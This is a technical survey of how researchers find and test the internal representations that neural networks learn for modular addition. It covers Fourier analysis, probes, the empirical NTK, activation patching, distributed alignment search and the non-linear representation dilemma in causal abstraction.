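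The evidence suggests that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms, but that networks with standard attention often combine them. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested such hybrids. A network's scores can fit the Clock formula even when its hidden layer works mostly like a Pizza, so that fit isn't enough to call the whole network a Clock.

### Why training finds sines and cosines

Symmetry partly explains why training finds sines and cosines, even though a network could also solve the problem by memorising a table or arranging the numbers in some other way. The addition table stays the same if we add 1 to both a and the answer. Shifting a cosine in this way changes only its phase, which makes sines and cosines natural building blocks for the task.

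He and colleagues analysed training in more detail for neurons that square their input and start with small weights. Before training, each neuron's random weights mix all the available frequencies. Early in training, each frequency in each neuron develops almost independently. Let φ be a frequency's phase in the input weights and ψ its phase in the output weights. The frequency's growth rate depends on cos(2φ − ψ), and its phases shift at a rate that depends on sin(2φ − ψ). Training therefore brings ψ towards 2φ, and growth speeds up as the phases align.

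A frequency's component in a neuron also grows faster as it gets larger, so the frequency that starts with the best combination of size and phase alignment soon dominates the neuron. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. It explains why most neurons have one main frequency and why, as Yip et al. found, their output phase is twice their input phase. With enough neurons, every frequency dominates at least one, and the phases spread around the circle, as the integral requires.

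*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a theory of feature learning in two-layer networks, also covers modular addition with squared inputs. It predicts that the network as a whole gains its frequencies one at a time, with a plateau in training before each new one. This may be compatible with the competition that He and colleagues describe, which takes place within individual neurons, because some neurons could settle on a frequency much earlier than others.

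A network can learn frequencies before it gets unseen pairs right, which helps explain the delay in grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, memorisation dominated for the first 1,400 passes through the data, and the Fourier solution then developed until about pass 9,400. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose only when weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the rest of the memorised solution. When He and colleagues held out 25% of pairs, they observed a similar sequence. All the frequencies grew during memorisation, and weight decay later removed the weaker ones from each neuron.

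According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), earlier studies show that a circle usually appears in the last layer's weights before the embeddings form one. The circle is surprising because neural collapse, a theory of how classifiers arrange their classes late in training, predicts equally separated classes in p − 1 dimensions, while a circle needs only two.

Most of these accounts analyse the weights as sums of sines and cosines from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that this assumes frequencies are the right way to describe the task. It instead derives the largest terms in the gradient (the direction in which training changes the weights) from statistics of the training pairs, and uses them to explain which frequencies come to dominate. It studies two-layer networks with a learned embedding, trained with some labels randomly corrupted, so this explanation still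 needs testing in transformers whose attention can multiply the inputs.

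## Finding the representation inside a modular addition network

Researchers found the Clock and the Pizza with a few standard methods. They usually start by looking for structure in the embeddings and end by deleting parts of the computation to see whether the network still works. The later steps require more knowledge of the task.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
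| Principal components | the p embeddings | directions, ranked by how much the embeddings vary along them | important structure varies a lot |
| Fourier transform of weights | embeddings or output weights, listed in order from 0 to p − 1 | the strength of each frequency | adding 1 is the natural step between numbers |
| Two-dimensional transform | one neuron's activation on all p² pairs | the strength of each wave in a, in b and in both | the same, plus a complete set of pairs |
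| Frequency deletion | answer scores or activations, and a frequency to remove | the change in loss | which frequencies are worth removing |

### Principal components of the embeddings

In the transformer with p = 113, the embeddings are 113 points in 128 dimensions. The first step is to look at their leading principal components. A circle of radius r has variance r²/2 along every direction in its plane, so it appears as two components with equal variance, and plotting one against the other shows the circle.

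These plots can be confusing because consecutive numbers are rarely neighbours on the circle. At frequency 14, adding 8 to a number moves it 14 × 8 = 112 steps around the circle, where 113 steps make a full turn, so 8 sits next to 0. If circles at two frequencies have similar radii, the components can also mix them, so that no single plot shows a clean circle.

To avoid this mixing in the hidden layer, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped the neurons by main frequency and analysed each group separately. In the network that received its two embeddings side by side, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus. They also used Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids. These are 1, 0 and 0 for a disc, 1, 1 and 0 for a circle, and 1, 2 and 1 for a torus, so researchers can use them to tell the Pizza's disc from the Clock's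 circle without judging a plot by eye.

### Fourier transforms of the weights

A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of p numbers as a sum of waves. For p = 113, these are a constant and a cosine and sine at each of 56 frequencies. To transform the embeddings, a researcher takes each of the 128 dimensions in turn, lists its values for a = 0, 1, …, 112, and transforms that list. Balcells (2024), who replicated the work on this transformer step by step in *Grokking Modular Addition*, found this counterintuitive because it is more natural to look at all 128 values for one number. Squaring each frequency's coefficients and adding them up over the 128 dimensions gives the strength of that frequency.

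Any list of numbers, even a random one, has a Fourier transform, because the transform is only a change of coordinates. The evidence for a Fourier representation is that only a few frequencies are strong. Random embeddings would have about 1/56 of their variance at each frequency, whereas the trained embeddings have almost all of theirs at six frequencies.

The output weights need one extra step, which *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of notes on the same network, explains. Multiplying the two weight matrices after the hidden layer gives a table with 113 rows, one for each answer, and 512 columns, one for each neuron. Taking the Fourier transform of each column gives two lists of 512 numbers for every frequency, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Each list is a direction in the hidden layer that the output layer uses. When Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the table from five frequencies,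 the norm of the error was under 0.55% of the table's norm.

The Fourier analysis depends on listing the numbers in the right order. Suppose someone replaced the numbers with randomly assigned code words. The network would learn the task just as well, because one-hot inputs have no built-in order, but a Fourier transform over the code words in alphabetical order would look like noise.

Other groups (sets with an operation that behaves like addition or combining rotations) need different waves. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) covers pairs of remainders, such as one modulo 3 and one modulo 5, where each frequency is a pair of numbers. With the right waves, each neuron's weights were again concentrated on one frequency, but finding this required knowing the group.

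Training doesn't guarantee that a neuron will settle on one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, found an exception for a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table without weight decay. One neuron can't solve the task, so this doesn't contradict the results from wide networks. But it does mean researchers should measure how concentrated each neuron is on one frequency instead of assuming that it is.

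### The two-dimensional transform

The transform of the weights shows which frequencies a network uses but not whether it has combined a and b. To find out, a researcher runs the network on all 12,769 pairs and arranges each neuron's activations in a 113 × 113 grid, with a along one side and b along the other. Balcells called this rearrangement the most interesting conceptual leap of the exercise, because the grids show regular stripes and patches before any transform.

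The two-dimensional transform then rewrites the grid as a sum of products of waves. Each nonzero frequency w has eight terms that involve no other frequency. Four depend on only one input (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb), and four are products of a wave in a and a wave in b, such as cos wa cos wb. The pattern of terms shows what the neuron computes.

| Quantity | Terms in its transform |
|---|---|
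| cos wa | cos wa |
| cos wa + cos wb, as in the Pizza's midpoint | cos wa and cos wb, equally strong |
| cos w(a + b) | cos wa cos wb and sin wa sin wb, equally strong with opposite signs |
| cos w(a − b) | cos wa cos wb and sin wa sin wb, equally strong with the same sign |

Nanda and colleagues applied this to the directions that the output layer reads. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos wa cos wb and −43.6 sin wa sin wb, and their sum is very close to 44.1 cos w(a + b). If the network had computed only the first product, the result would have been an equal mixture of cos w(a + b) and cos w(a − b).

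Balcells also used the transform to sort the neurons, assigning each one to the frequency with the most energy (the sum of its squared coefficients). This recovered the same 433 well-explained neurons in five clusters. The other 79 responded to the same frequencies less exclusively and were active on almost every input.

### Deleting one frequency at a time

A strong frequency could still be irrelevant to the output. To test whether a frequency matters, a researcher takes the Fourier transform of the answer scores or activations, sets the coefficients for that frequency to zero, transforms back and measures the loss. When Nanda and colleagues did this to the answer scores, removing any of the five main frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only 40 terms at the main frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

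Balcells deleted each cluster's contribution to the answer scores instead.

| Cluster removed | Neurons in the cluster | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.0000002 |
| frequency 14 | 44 | 0.0002 |
| frequency 35 | 93 | 0.0005 |
| frequency 41 | 145 | 0.0019 |
| frequency 42 | 87 | 0.0052 |
| frequency 52 | 64 | 0.0244 |
| no clear frequency | 79 | 0.0000011 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies multiplies the loss by about 1,000 or more. But even a loss of 0.0244 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct answer, so Balcells concluded that the network can lose any single frequency without failing catastrophically. The frequencies compensate for one another, so deleting them one at a time understates how much the network relies on them together. The number of neurons in a cluster is also a poor guide to its importance, since the largest cluster ranks only third.

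Balcells also kept only the cosines and sines of w(a + b) at the main frequencies, and the loss fell more than a hundredfold. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a filter that keeps only functions of a + b averages the scores over all 113 pairs with the same answer. If a network had memorised 30% of the pairs, the averaging would spread their correct scores to the other 70%. This is less of a concern because Nanda and colleagues found that the loss under a very similar filter stayed high while their network was memorising.

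### What probes find at one frequency

These methods describe activations as functions of a and b. A probe instead asks what someone could compute from the activations, and the Pizza's disc shows how much the answer depends on the probe. It helps to write the point (cos θ, sin θ) as the complex number exp(iθ), because multiplying two such numbers adds their angles. Let p be odd, and suppose that the activation is the sum of the two points,

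x = exp(iwa) + exp(iwb),

and that the target is the point for the answer, exp(iw(a + b)).

A linear probe can use only x, its complex conjugate x* and a constant. These terms contain only waves in a alone or in b alone, but the target is a wave in both, so the probe explains none of the target's variance. The same is true of any linear probe on the Pizza's disc.

A quadratic probe can also use

x² = exp(2iwa) + exp(2iwb) + 2 exp(iw(a + b)).

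The last term is the target, doubled, and the other two are unwanted. The best quadratic probe is x²/3. Its error consists of three waves, each of size 1/3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes the standard result that different waves are orthogonal when averaged over all inputs, so their squared sizes simply add. The average squared error is therefore 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, and the probe explains two thirds of the variance. The remaining quadratic terms, |x|² and (x*)², can't help, because they share no waves with x² or the target. (The exception is when 3k is a multiple of p. Then x* contains exactly the two unwanted waves, and x² − x* is twice the target. For a prime p above 3 this never happens.)

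Dividing by the squared length removes the error completely. Since

x = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · exp(iw(a + b)/2),

x² is 4 cos²(w(a − b)/2) times the target, and |x|² is 4 cos²(w(a − b)/2). So x²/|x|² is exactly the target for every pair. The division is always possible, because x is never zero when p is odd.

For 3 + 5 mod 7 at k = 1, the activation is (−1.12, −0.54) and its square is (0.97, 1.22). The quadratic probe gives (0.32, 0.41). Dividing the square by |x|² = 1.55 gives (0.62, 0.78), the point for the correct answer, 1.

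The quadratic probe's output points in the right direction for every pair, though it is too short here and too long for some other pairs. If p is prime and the researcher picks the answer whose point is closest in angle, the probe is always right. It therefore has an accuracy of 100% but explains 67% of the variance, so a researcher should say which score a claim is based on.

The quadratic probe becomes exact if the activation also carries the doubled frequency, as most neurons in Yip and colleagues' networks did, weakly. Let x₂ = exp(2iwa) + exp(2iwb). These are the two unwanted waves, so

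(x² − x₂)/2 = exp(iw(a + b)).

Discs at other frequencies can help too. If a layer has discs at frequencies 14 and 42, for example, the product of one and the conjugate of the other contains the waves at frequency 28 that the probe for frequency 14 must cancel. A quadratic probe on both discs explains 80% of the target.

None of this shows that the network has begun to add. If a layer kept the two points separate, as in the torus, a quadratic probe would recover the target exactly, because the target is their product, exp(iwa) · exp(iwb). The probe therefore scores higher on a layer that hasn't combined its inputs than on the Pizza's disc.

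### The empirical neural tangent kernel

A researcher using the methods above has to choose a layer and, for the Fourier transforms, an ordering of the numbers. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tried to find features from the gradients of the whole network instead. For two inputs u and v, the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) is

K_ij(u, v) = Σ_μ (∂f_i(u)/∂W_μ)(∂f_j(v)/∂W_μ),

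where f_i is the network's i-th output and the sum runs over all its weights W_μ. It measures how much a small change to the weights that raises output j on input v would also raise output i on input u. Two inputs that the network handles with the same weights should have a large value.

For a fixed output and N inputs, the kernel is an N × N table. Each eigenvector of this table assigns one number to every input, as a feature does. Lin proposed that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features the network has learned.

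One test used a network with p = 29, a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and squared activations. The eigenvalues fell in two steps, each after a block of 56 eigenvectors. Lin compared each block with the sines and cosines of a and of a + b, and scored the overlap from 0 to 28.

| Eigenvectors | Waves in a | Waves in a + b | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 56 | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Next 56 | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

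The second block's overlap with the waves in a + b grew during training, fastest around the start of grokking. The first block matched the waves in a and b before training began, so this match isn't evidence of learning. Part of the kernel is multiplied by the number of inputs that two pairs share, and this alone favours functions of a or of b.

These scores also don't show that the network uses sines and cosines. With p = 29 there are 14 frequencies, and every function of a that averages to zero is a weighted sum of their 28 sines and cosines. An overlap near 28 therefore shows only that the block contains functions of a, or in the second case functions of the answer.

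The test on a one-layer transformer is more informative, because the network used only two frequencies, 1 and 12. In three sets of weights, the overlap of the five leading eigenvectors with cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb at those frequencies was 3.86 to 3.90 out of 4, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for random vectors. These sums are the coordinates of the Pizza's disc, found here in a transformer with standard attention.

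Lin also applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using passages from simple children's stories. The eigenvectors matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the same number of principal components did. Storing all the gradients for 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs of a model with 100 million weights would take 40,000 gigabytes, so Lin used an approximation for Gemma that avoids storing them all.

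The method's main limitation is that it finds a group of eigenvectors, while the individual features can be any mixture of them. In an earlier version of the study, Lin separated the frequencies by looking for mixtures that change little between a and a + 1. Lin acknowledged that this brings back the assumption about ordering.

### Comparing layers without a target

In *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) looked for where a network's computation changes, without specifying what it computes. For each layer, they measured the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. They then compared layers using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much two layers' sets of distances differ when the inputs are matched between layers as well as possible. The layers can have different widths,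 and rotating or reflecting a layer's activations doesn't change the result.

Their main test chained three modular sums:

c₁ = (a + b) mod 59, c₂ = (c₁ + b) mod 31, c = (c₂ + b) mod 17.

They trained two three-block transformers, and both were 100% accurate on validation data. The first was trained a block at a time, so that its first block had to output c₁ and its second block c₂. The other was trained end to end. In the first network, the method searched 93 sets of activations and correctly matched c₁ to the end of the first block and c₂ to the end of the second.

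In the network trained end to end, the best linear probes had errors of 52% for c₁ and 93% for c₂, but small neural network probes predicted both perfectly. The neural network probes predicted c₂ perfectly even from the end of the first block, so either the network had finished two of the three sums by then, or the probe did some of the arithmetic itself. Their accuracy therefore may not mean that the network stored these values nonlinearly.

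When Gao and colleagues compared the layers, they saw three groups in the first network and noted that it had learned to compute three sums. But one group ran from about layer 20 to layer 44, across the boundary between the first two blocks, and resembled layers 52 to 72. The groups seem to reflect types of component, such as attention weights, at least as much as the three sums. In a one-block transformer trained on a single sum, the largest changes were inside attention, so a researcher could look there next.

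The freedom to re-pair the inputs is a serious weakness for modular addition, because the method doesn't distinguish a layer that has done the addition from one that has only copied an input. Suppose one layer places each input (a, b) at the point for a, and another places it at the point for a + b. Matching (a, b) in the first layer with (a − b, b) in the second preserves every distance exactly, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is zero.

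### Testing for group properties

In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and simpler networks on modular addition and on the operations of other groups, including permutations and the symmetries of polygons. Without first working out which algorithm the networks used, they tested whether the networks had learned general facts about an operation.

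Kvinge and colleagues tested commutativity by measuring how often a network gave the same answer, right or wrong, to (a, b) and (b, a). They compared this with agreement on other pairs with equal sums. In five transformers trained on addition modulo 100, agreement fell early in training, but it fell less and recovered sooner for swapped pairs. The activations for swapped pairs were also more similar than those for other pairs with equal sums. For a number that never appeared in training, agreement stayed above the 1% expected from independent guesses but never recovered from its early fall. They considered each result fairly weak alone but the combination suggestive.

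A Pizza would produce this similarity result. Swapping a and b leaves x unchanged, while other pairs with the same sum lie at different distances from the centre. In a pure Clock, all pairs with the same sum would share one point, so swapped pairs would be no more similar than the others. But a transformer uses the same embedding for a number in either position, so some of this symmetry comes from the architecture.

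The experiments showed no sign that networks treat zero as special. Accuracy on sums with zero tracked overall accuracy, and no network could reliably add zero to a number that was absent from its training data. That failure is only weak evidence, because a network doesn't learn what an input stands for if the input never appears in training.

The last test concerned subgroups, which are smaller sets closed under the operation, such as the even numbers modulo 100. Linear probes could often detect whether both inputs belonged to a subgroup, and did better than on random sets of the same size. Results varied a lot between training runs, and probes scored near chance on some networks that had learned the operation well. For modular addition, Fourier features would explain why a probe succeeds. With modulus 100 and frequency 50, cos wa is 1 when a is even and −1 when a is odd, so cos wa + cos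 wb is 2 only when both inputs are even. The test doesn't work when p is prime, because the only subgroups are zero alone and the whole set.

### Which methods could find an unfamiliar feature

The Fourier transforms and frequency deletion, which depend on suspecting Fourier structure, would fail on the network trained on code words. Principal components, the eNTK's eigenvectors, the distances between layers and the agreement on swapped pairs would be unchanged, because none of them uses the order of the numbers. If the principal components showed a clean circle, the researcher could read a suitable order by going round it, and the Fourier transform would then work.

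Principal components are therefore the best place to start, but they are poor at finding a nonlinear feature that doesn't form a recognisable shape or that accounts for little of the variance. Layer comparison can only suggest where to search, and each group test checks for one property chosen in advance.

The eNTK looks more promising because it produces candidate features without labels. Its usefulness for finding nonlinear features depends on which layer's weights are used to compute it. For the final layer's weights, the kernel at a fixed output is the dot product of two inputs' activations, so its eigenvectors are linear functions of the activation, much like principal components. For earlier weights, the kernel also includes gradients from later layers, so its eigenvectors can be nonlinear functions of the activation.

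So far, though, Lin has scored the eigenvectors only against features chosen in advance. Clustering the vectors of a sparse autoencoder has done better. It found the weekday circle without labels, although someone still had to recognise the circle as the days of the week. A fairer test of the eNTK would use a network, such as the BlueDot classifier, with a planted feature that the researcher doesn't know.

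## Testing a representation by swapping activations

Most of the methods for finding features show what a layer's activations contain, but not whether later layers use it. Deleting a frequency tests this by damaging the activation. If the loss rises, the network was using something at that frequency, but the test doesn't show what that something represents. A more specific test copies part of one input's activation into another's and checks whether the answer changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

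### Readable but unused

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compared probes with swaps in the language model Pythia-6.9B, in their paper on *pyvene*, a software library for such tests. Their prompts had the form "John walked because", with one of 47 typically male or 10 typically female names, and the model always continued with the matching pronoun. Linear probes for gender were 100% accurate at almost every layer and word position. But when the researchers swapped activations along a single learned direction between prompts, the pronoun changed as expected at far fewer layers and positions.

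The design of a transformer partly explains this. In the last layer, only the activation at the last word position determines the next word. The name's gender may still be readable at the name's position in that layer, but it can't affect the pronoun from there.

The perfect probe scores are also weak evidence on their own, because the probes had 4,096 activations with which to fit only 57 different prompts. The swaps are limited too, because a swap along one direction could fail where the model spreads gender over several directions.

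### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher tries to change the network's answer on the base by replacing activations with those from the source.

1. Run the network on the source and record the part of the activation that should encode a chosen variable.
2. Run the network on the base up to the same layer.
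3. Replace that part of the base's activation with the recorded part, and leave the rest alone.
4. Run the remaining layers and note the answer.
5. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the chosen variable the value it has for the source. This is the predicted answer.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's answer matches the prediction.

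For example, in addition modulo 7, the base could be 3 + 5 and the source 2 + 4. The network normally outputs 1 for the base and 6 for the source. If the swapped part encodes only a, the network should compute 2 + 5 and output 0. If the output stays at 1, later layers probably don't use that part. If it becomes 6, the part also carried information about b.

Suppose the layer stores the two numbers as separate points on a circle with k = 1. Before the swap it holds (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5. The swap replaces the first point with (−0.22, 0.97), the point for 2. The Clock's identities then give

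cos 7w = (−0.22)(−0.22) − (0.97)(−0.97) ≈ 1

sin 7w = (0.97)(−0.22) + (−0.22)(−0.97) = 0,

and (1, 0) is the point for 0, as predicted.

The swap can fail even if the researcher has found a part that the network uses. Suppose the network adds up scores from frequencies 1, 2 and 3, but the researcher swaps *a* only at frequency 1. That frequency now favours 0, while the other two still favour 1. The total score is 2.62 for 1 and −0.12 for 0, so the answer doesn't change. To change it, the researcher has to swap *a* at all three frequencies.

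If the swapped part had no effect on the network's output, the network would still score 1/7, or 14%, on randomly chosen pairs, because its usual answer matches the prediction whenever the source and base have the same a. For a task with two equally common answers, guessing scores 50%.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show which algorithm the network uses, because the Clock, the Pizza and the method taught in school all predict the same answer, 2 + 5. To tell them apart, a researcher has to swap a variable that only one of them contains, such as the Clock's point for a + b at the input to the hidden layer.

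### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the theory behind these tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network has the same effect as making the matching intervention on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ maps activations to values of the algorithm's variables, and ω maps i to an intervention on the algorithm. In the example, i is the swap and ω(i) sets a to 2. Both sides then give a = 2, b = 5 and the answer 0.

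In the simplest case, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines this kind of alignment as a division of the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the rest. Many different activations in a block can represent the same value.

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neuron. Suppose x encodes a and y encodes b, but the two neurons hold (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2. Copying either neuron's value from the source changes both x and y. Rotating the activation by 45° puts x and y on separate coordinates, so the researcher can swap x alone and then rotate back.

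### Learning the rotation

A team led by Atticus Geiger introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation from examples. The researcher first decides how many of the rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. DAS then makes many swaps, compares the network's answers with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the predicted answers more likely. The network's weights stay fixed. Finally, the researcher measures the accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

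A DAS swap changes the base's activation to

h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the learned subspace. If a layer holds only the Pizza's disc, there is no subspace for a alone, because every direction in the plane mixes a with b. The swap would have to take place in an earlier layer.

DAS can also fail because the network stores the variable in a curved form, as the small GRUs with onion codes did. To allow for this, researchers can replace the rotation with any invertible function φ, called an alignment map. They apply φ to both activations, swap the chosen coordinates, and apply the inverse of φ to get back to an activation that the network can use. A reversible network is a convenient choice for φ. Each of its layers splits the activation into halves h₁ and h₂ and computes

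y₁ = h₁ + F(h₂), then y₂ = h₂ + G(y₁).

F and G can be any neural networks, because subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ recovers h₂, and subtracting F(h₂) from y₁ recovers h₁.

### When the map does the arithmetic

A nonlinear map can make a swap succeed by doing part of the computation itself. Suppose a layer has already added a and b. It holds the point for the answer, v = exp(iw(a + b)), which the output layer uses, and a leftover copy of the point for a, u = exp(iwa), which doesn't affect the output. Someone might falsely claim that a and b are still separate at this layer and that later layers add them.

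Swapping activations through the map (u, v) → (u, vu*) seems to confirm the claim with 100% accuracy, but the map itself does the addition. Its second coordinate is exp(iwb), so a and b appear to have separate parts. For 3 + 5, the two coordinates are the points for 3 and 5. Replacing the first with the point for 2 and mapping back multiplies the points for 2 and 5 together, which changes v to the point for 7, the same point as 0. The output layer therefore gives the predicted answer, and the same happens for every pair of inputs.

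This mistake wouldn't happen with DAS. After a DAS swap, v is the sum of a term that depends only on the base and a term that depends only on the source. The prediction requires exp(iw(a′ + b)), where a′ comes from the source and b from the base. Over all pairs of inputs, this exponential is uncorrelated with any such sum, for the same reason that a linear probe can't recover a + b from the Pizza's disc.

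### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is completely general. If alignment maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions. The result covers interventions whose replacement values come from running the network on real inputs, as interchange interventions do. The conditions are:

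1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts, digital images and pairs of numbers modulo p.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it without a tie.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
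5. The network answers every input correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable in practice. They proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random starting weights meet the second condition with probability 1. That condition can fail in modular addition, where a layer that holds only the Pizza's disc has the same activation for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, so no map could recover a from it.

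The proof relies on swaps creating combinations that never occur naturally. In one layer of a network that adds modulo 7 and meets the conditions, the 49 inputs produce 49 different activations. The map can give each activation its own code number and write that number in every coordinate. The coordinate assigned to a then identifies the whole input, and therefore a.

Swapping that coordinate from 2 + 4 into 3 + 5 leaves one coordinate with the code for 2 + 4 and the others with the code for 3 + 5. No real input produces mismatched codes, so the inverse map can send this combination anywhere, including to an activation that later layers turn into 0, the answer to 2 + 5. There are 49 × 48 = 2,352 mismatched combinations, and each needs its own activation to keep the map invertible. Every answer has infinitely many activations to choose from, because a small enough change to an activation doesn't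 change the answer.

Sutter and colleagues repeat this construction one layer at a time, using the spare coordinates to preserve the information later layers need. The finished map is in effect a lookup table of the right answers to every swap.

The non-linear representation dilemma is the problem of choosing which maps to allow when testing for a representation. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss features that a network stores nonlinearly. If they allow any map, a successful test is not evidence that the network has the representation. There is no principled rule for choosing a limit in between. Probes have the same problem, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself.

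### Three maps on the equality task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues used a task whose input is two pairs of vectors. The correct answer is yes if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. They trained a three-layer network with 16 activations per layer to over 99% accuracy, then tried three kinds of alignment map.

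| Alignment map | Where it looks for a variable | Result in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | separate neurons | generally the lowest accuracy |
| Orthogonal matrix, as in DAS | flat subspaces | falls substantially at the third layer |
| Reversible network with ten layers | curved sets of activations | close to perfect at all three layers |

These results are for two algorithms. One compares each pair separately and then compares the outcomes. The other stores only whether the first pair matches. With linear maps, these variables appeared easiest to find in the early layers, but the difference between layers vanished with the reversible network.

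A third algorithm, which keeps a copy of the first vector, stayed at around 50% accuracy with every map, no better than guessing. The theorem suggests that some map should work, so the researchers looked at accuracy on the training swaps. The reversible network got over 99% right when there were 1,000 training swaps, but no more than 55% when there were 1,280,000. It could memorise a small table of swaps but couldn't learn the general map.

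Networks with random weights can't do the task, but the most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy on held-out swaps at the first layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Simpler maps did better as the network trained.

### Language models that cannot do the task

The second set of experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name was the first or second of the two. The algorithm then answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues tried to find this variable in the middle layer of four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

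Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with reversible networks as alignment maps, accuracy was perfect for all four model sizes before any training. It was lower for the two small models after full training, perhaps because their activations varied in only a few directions by then.

In the largest model, an eight-layer reversible network had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even though the model only started to learn the task at around step 3,000. One- and two-layer versions reached perfect accuracy later in training. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely.

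These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They are possible because the score counts only runs with a swap, and each of those runs passes through the map, which can supply an ability that the network lacks. The training of the map for the untrained 31-million-parameter model supports this explanation. The map's loss stayed level between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, much like the loss of a network that groks a task.

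*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes associational, interventional and counterfactual evidence, and warns that an observed effect may reflect the intervention procedure itself. A clear example is an untrained model that passes the test. A simple first check is to compare the accuracy of the swaps with the network's ordinary accuracy. If the swaps do better, the map must have contributed something. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes fail this check too.

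### New inputs and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the map will work on inputs it wasn't built for. Ordinary held-out swaps aren't a strict enough test of this, because the maps for untrained networks passed them. In a harder test, the training and test sets had no names in common, and the learned map had low accuracy on the test names.

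In their reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues also treat generalisation as the most important consideration. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that almost any physical object implements any computation if the definition of implementation is loose enough. Geiger and colleagues leave the definition as it is and accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is contrived, but they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation.

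Their example is a circuit for the equality task that checks the first pair and then computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. It never checks the second pair separately, but an invertible map can recover that check from the first check and the final answer, much as the map above recovered b from a and a + b. Saying that the circuit works by comparing each pair and then comparing the results suggests that it should also handle a new kind of symbol, such as arrows, as long as it can tell whether two arrows match, but a contrived map gives no reason to expect that.

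This reply seems right about what makes an algorithm useful as an explanation, and it replaces an argument about definitions with testable predictions. But it doesn't settle which maps to use. Geiger and colleagues expect the best restriction to differ between tasks and kinds of network. They also said they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model both stores nonlinearly and uses. That gives some support to linear maps as a default, but most searches so far have used linear tools, which can miss nonlinear variables.

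*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also mislead, by combining causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps made this more likely. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

A linear swap can make a network appear to use a feature it ignores. Let r be a coordinate that is 1 or −1 depending on the variable, and suppose later layers ignore it. Let d be a second coordinate that strongly affects the output but is 0 on every normal input. Suppose we swap along the diagonal direction between r and d, from a source at (1, 0) into a base at (−1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the base moves to (0, 1). Because d is now 1, the output changes as if the network used r. Swapping r alone or d alone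 would not change the output, so testing each direction separately would expose the problem.

Tighter limits on the map don't necessarily prevent this. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so a map can't magnify tiny differences between activations. But rotations, including the one in this example, meet that limit.

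As with probes, a researcher can repeat the test on an untrained network. A similar score there undermines the trained network's result. By this standard, the linear results for the largest Pythia model are much more convincing than the eight-layer results. Sutter and colleagues shared the intuition that this favours linear representation, but said they couldn't justify it formally.

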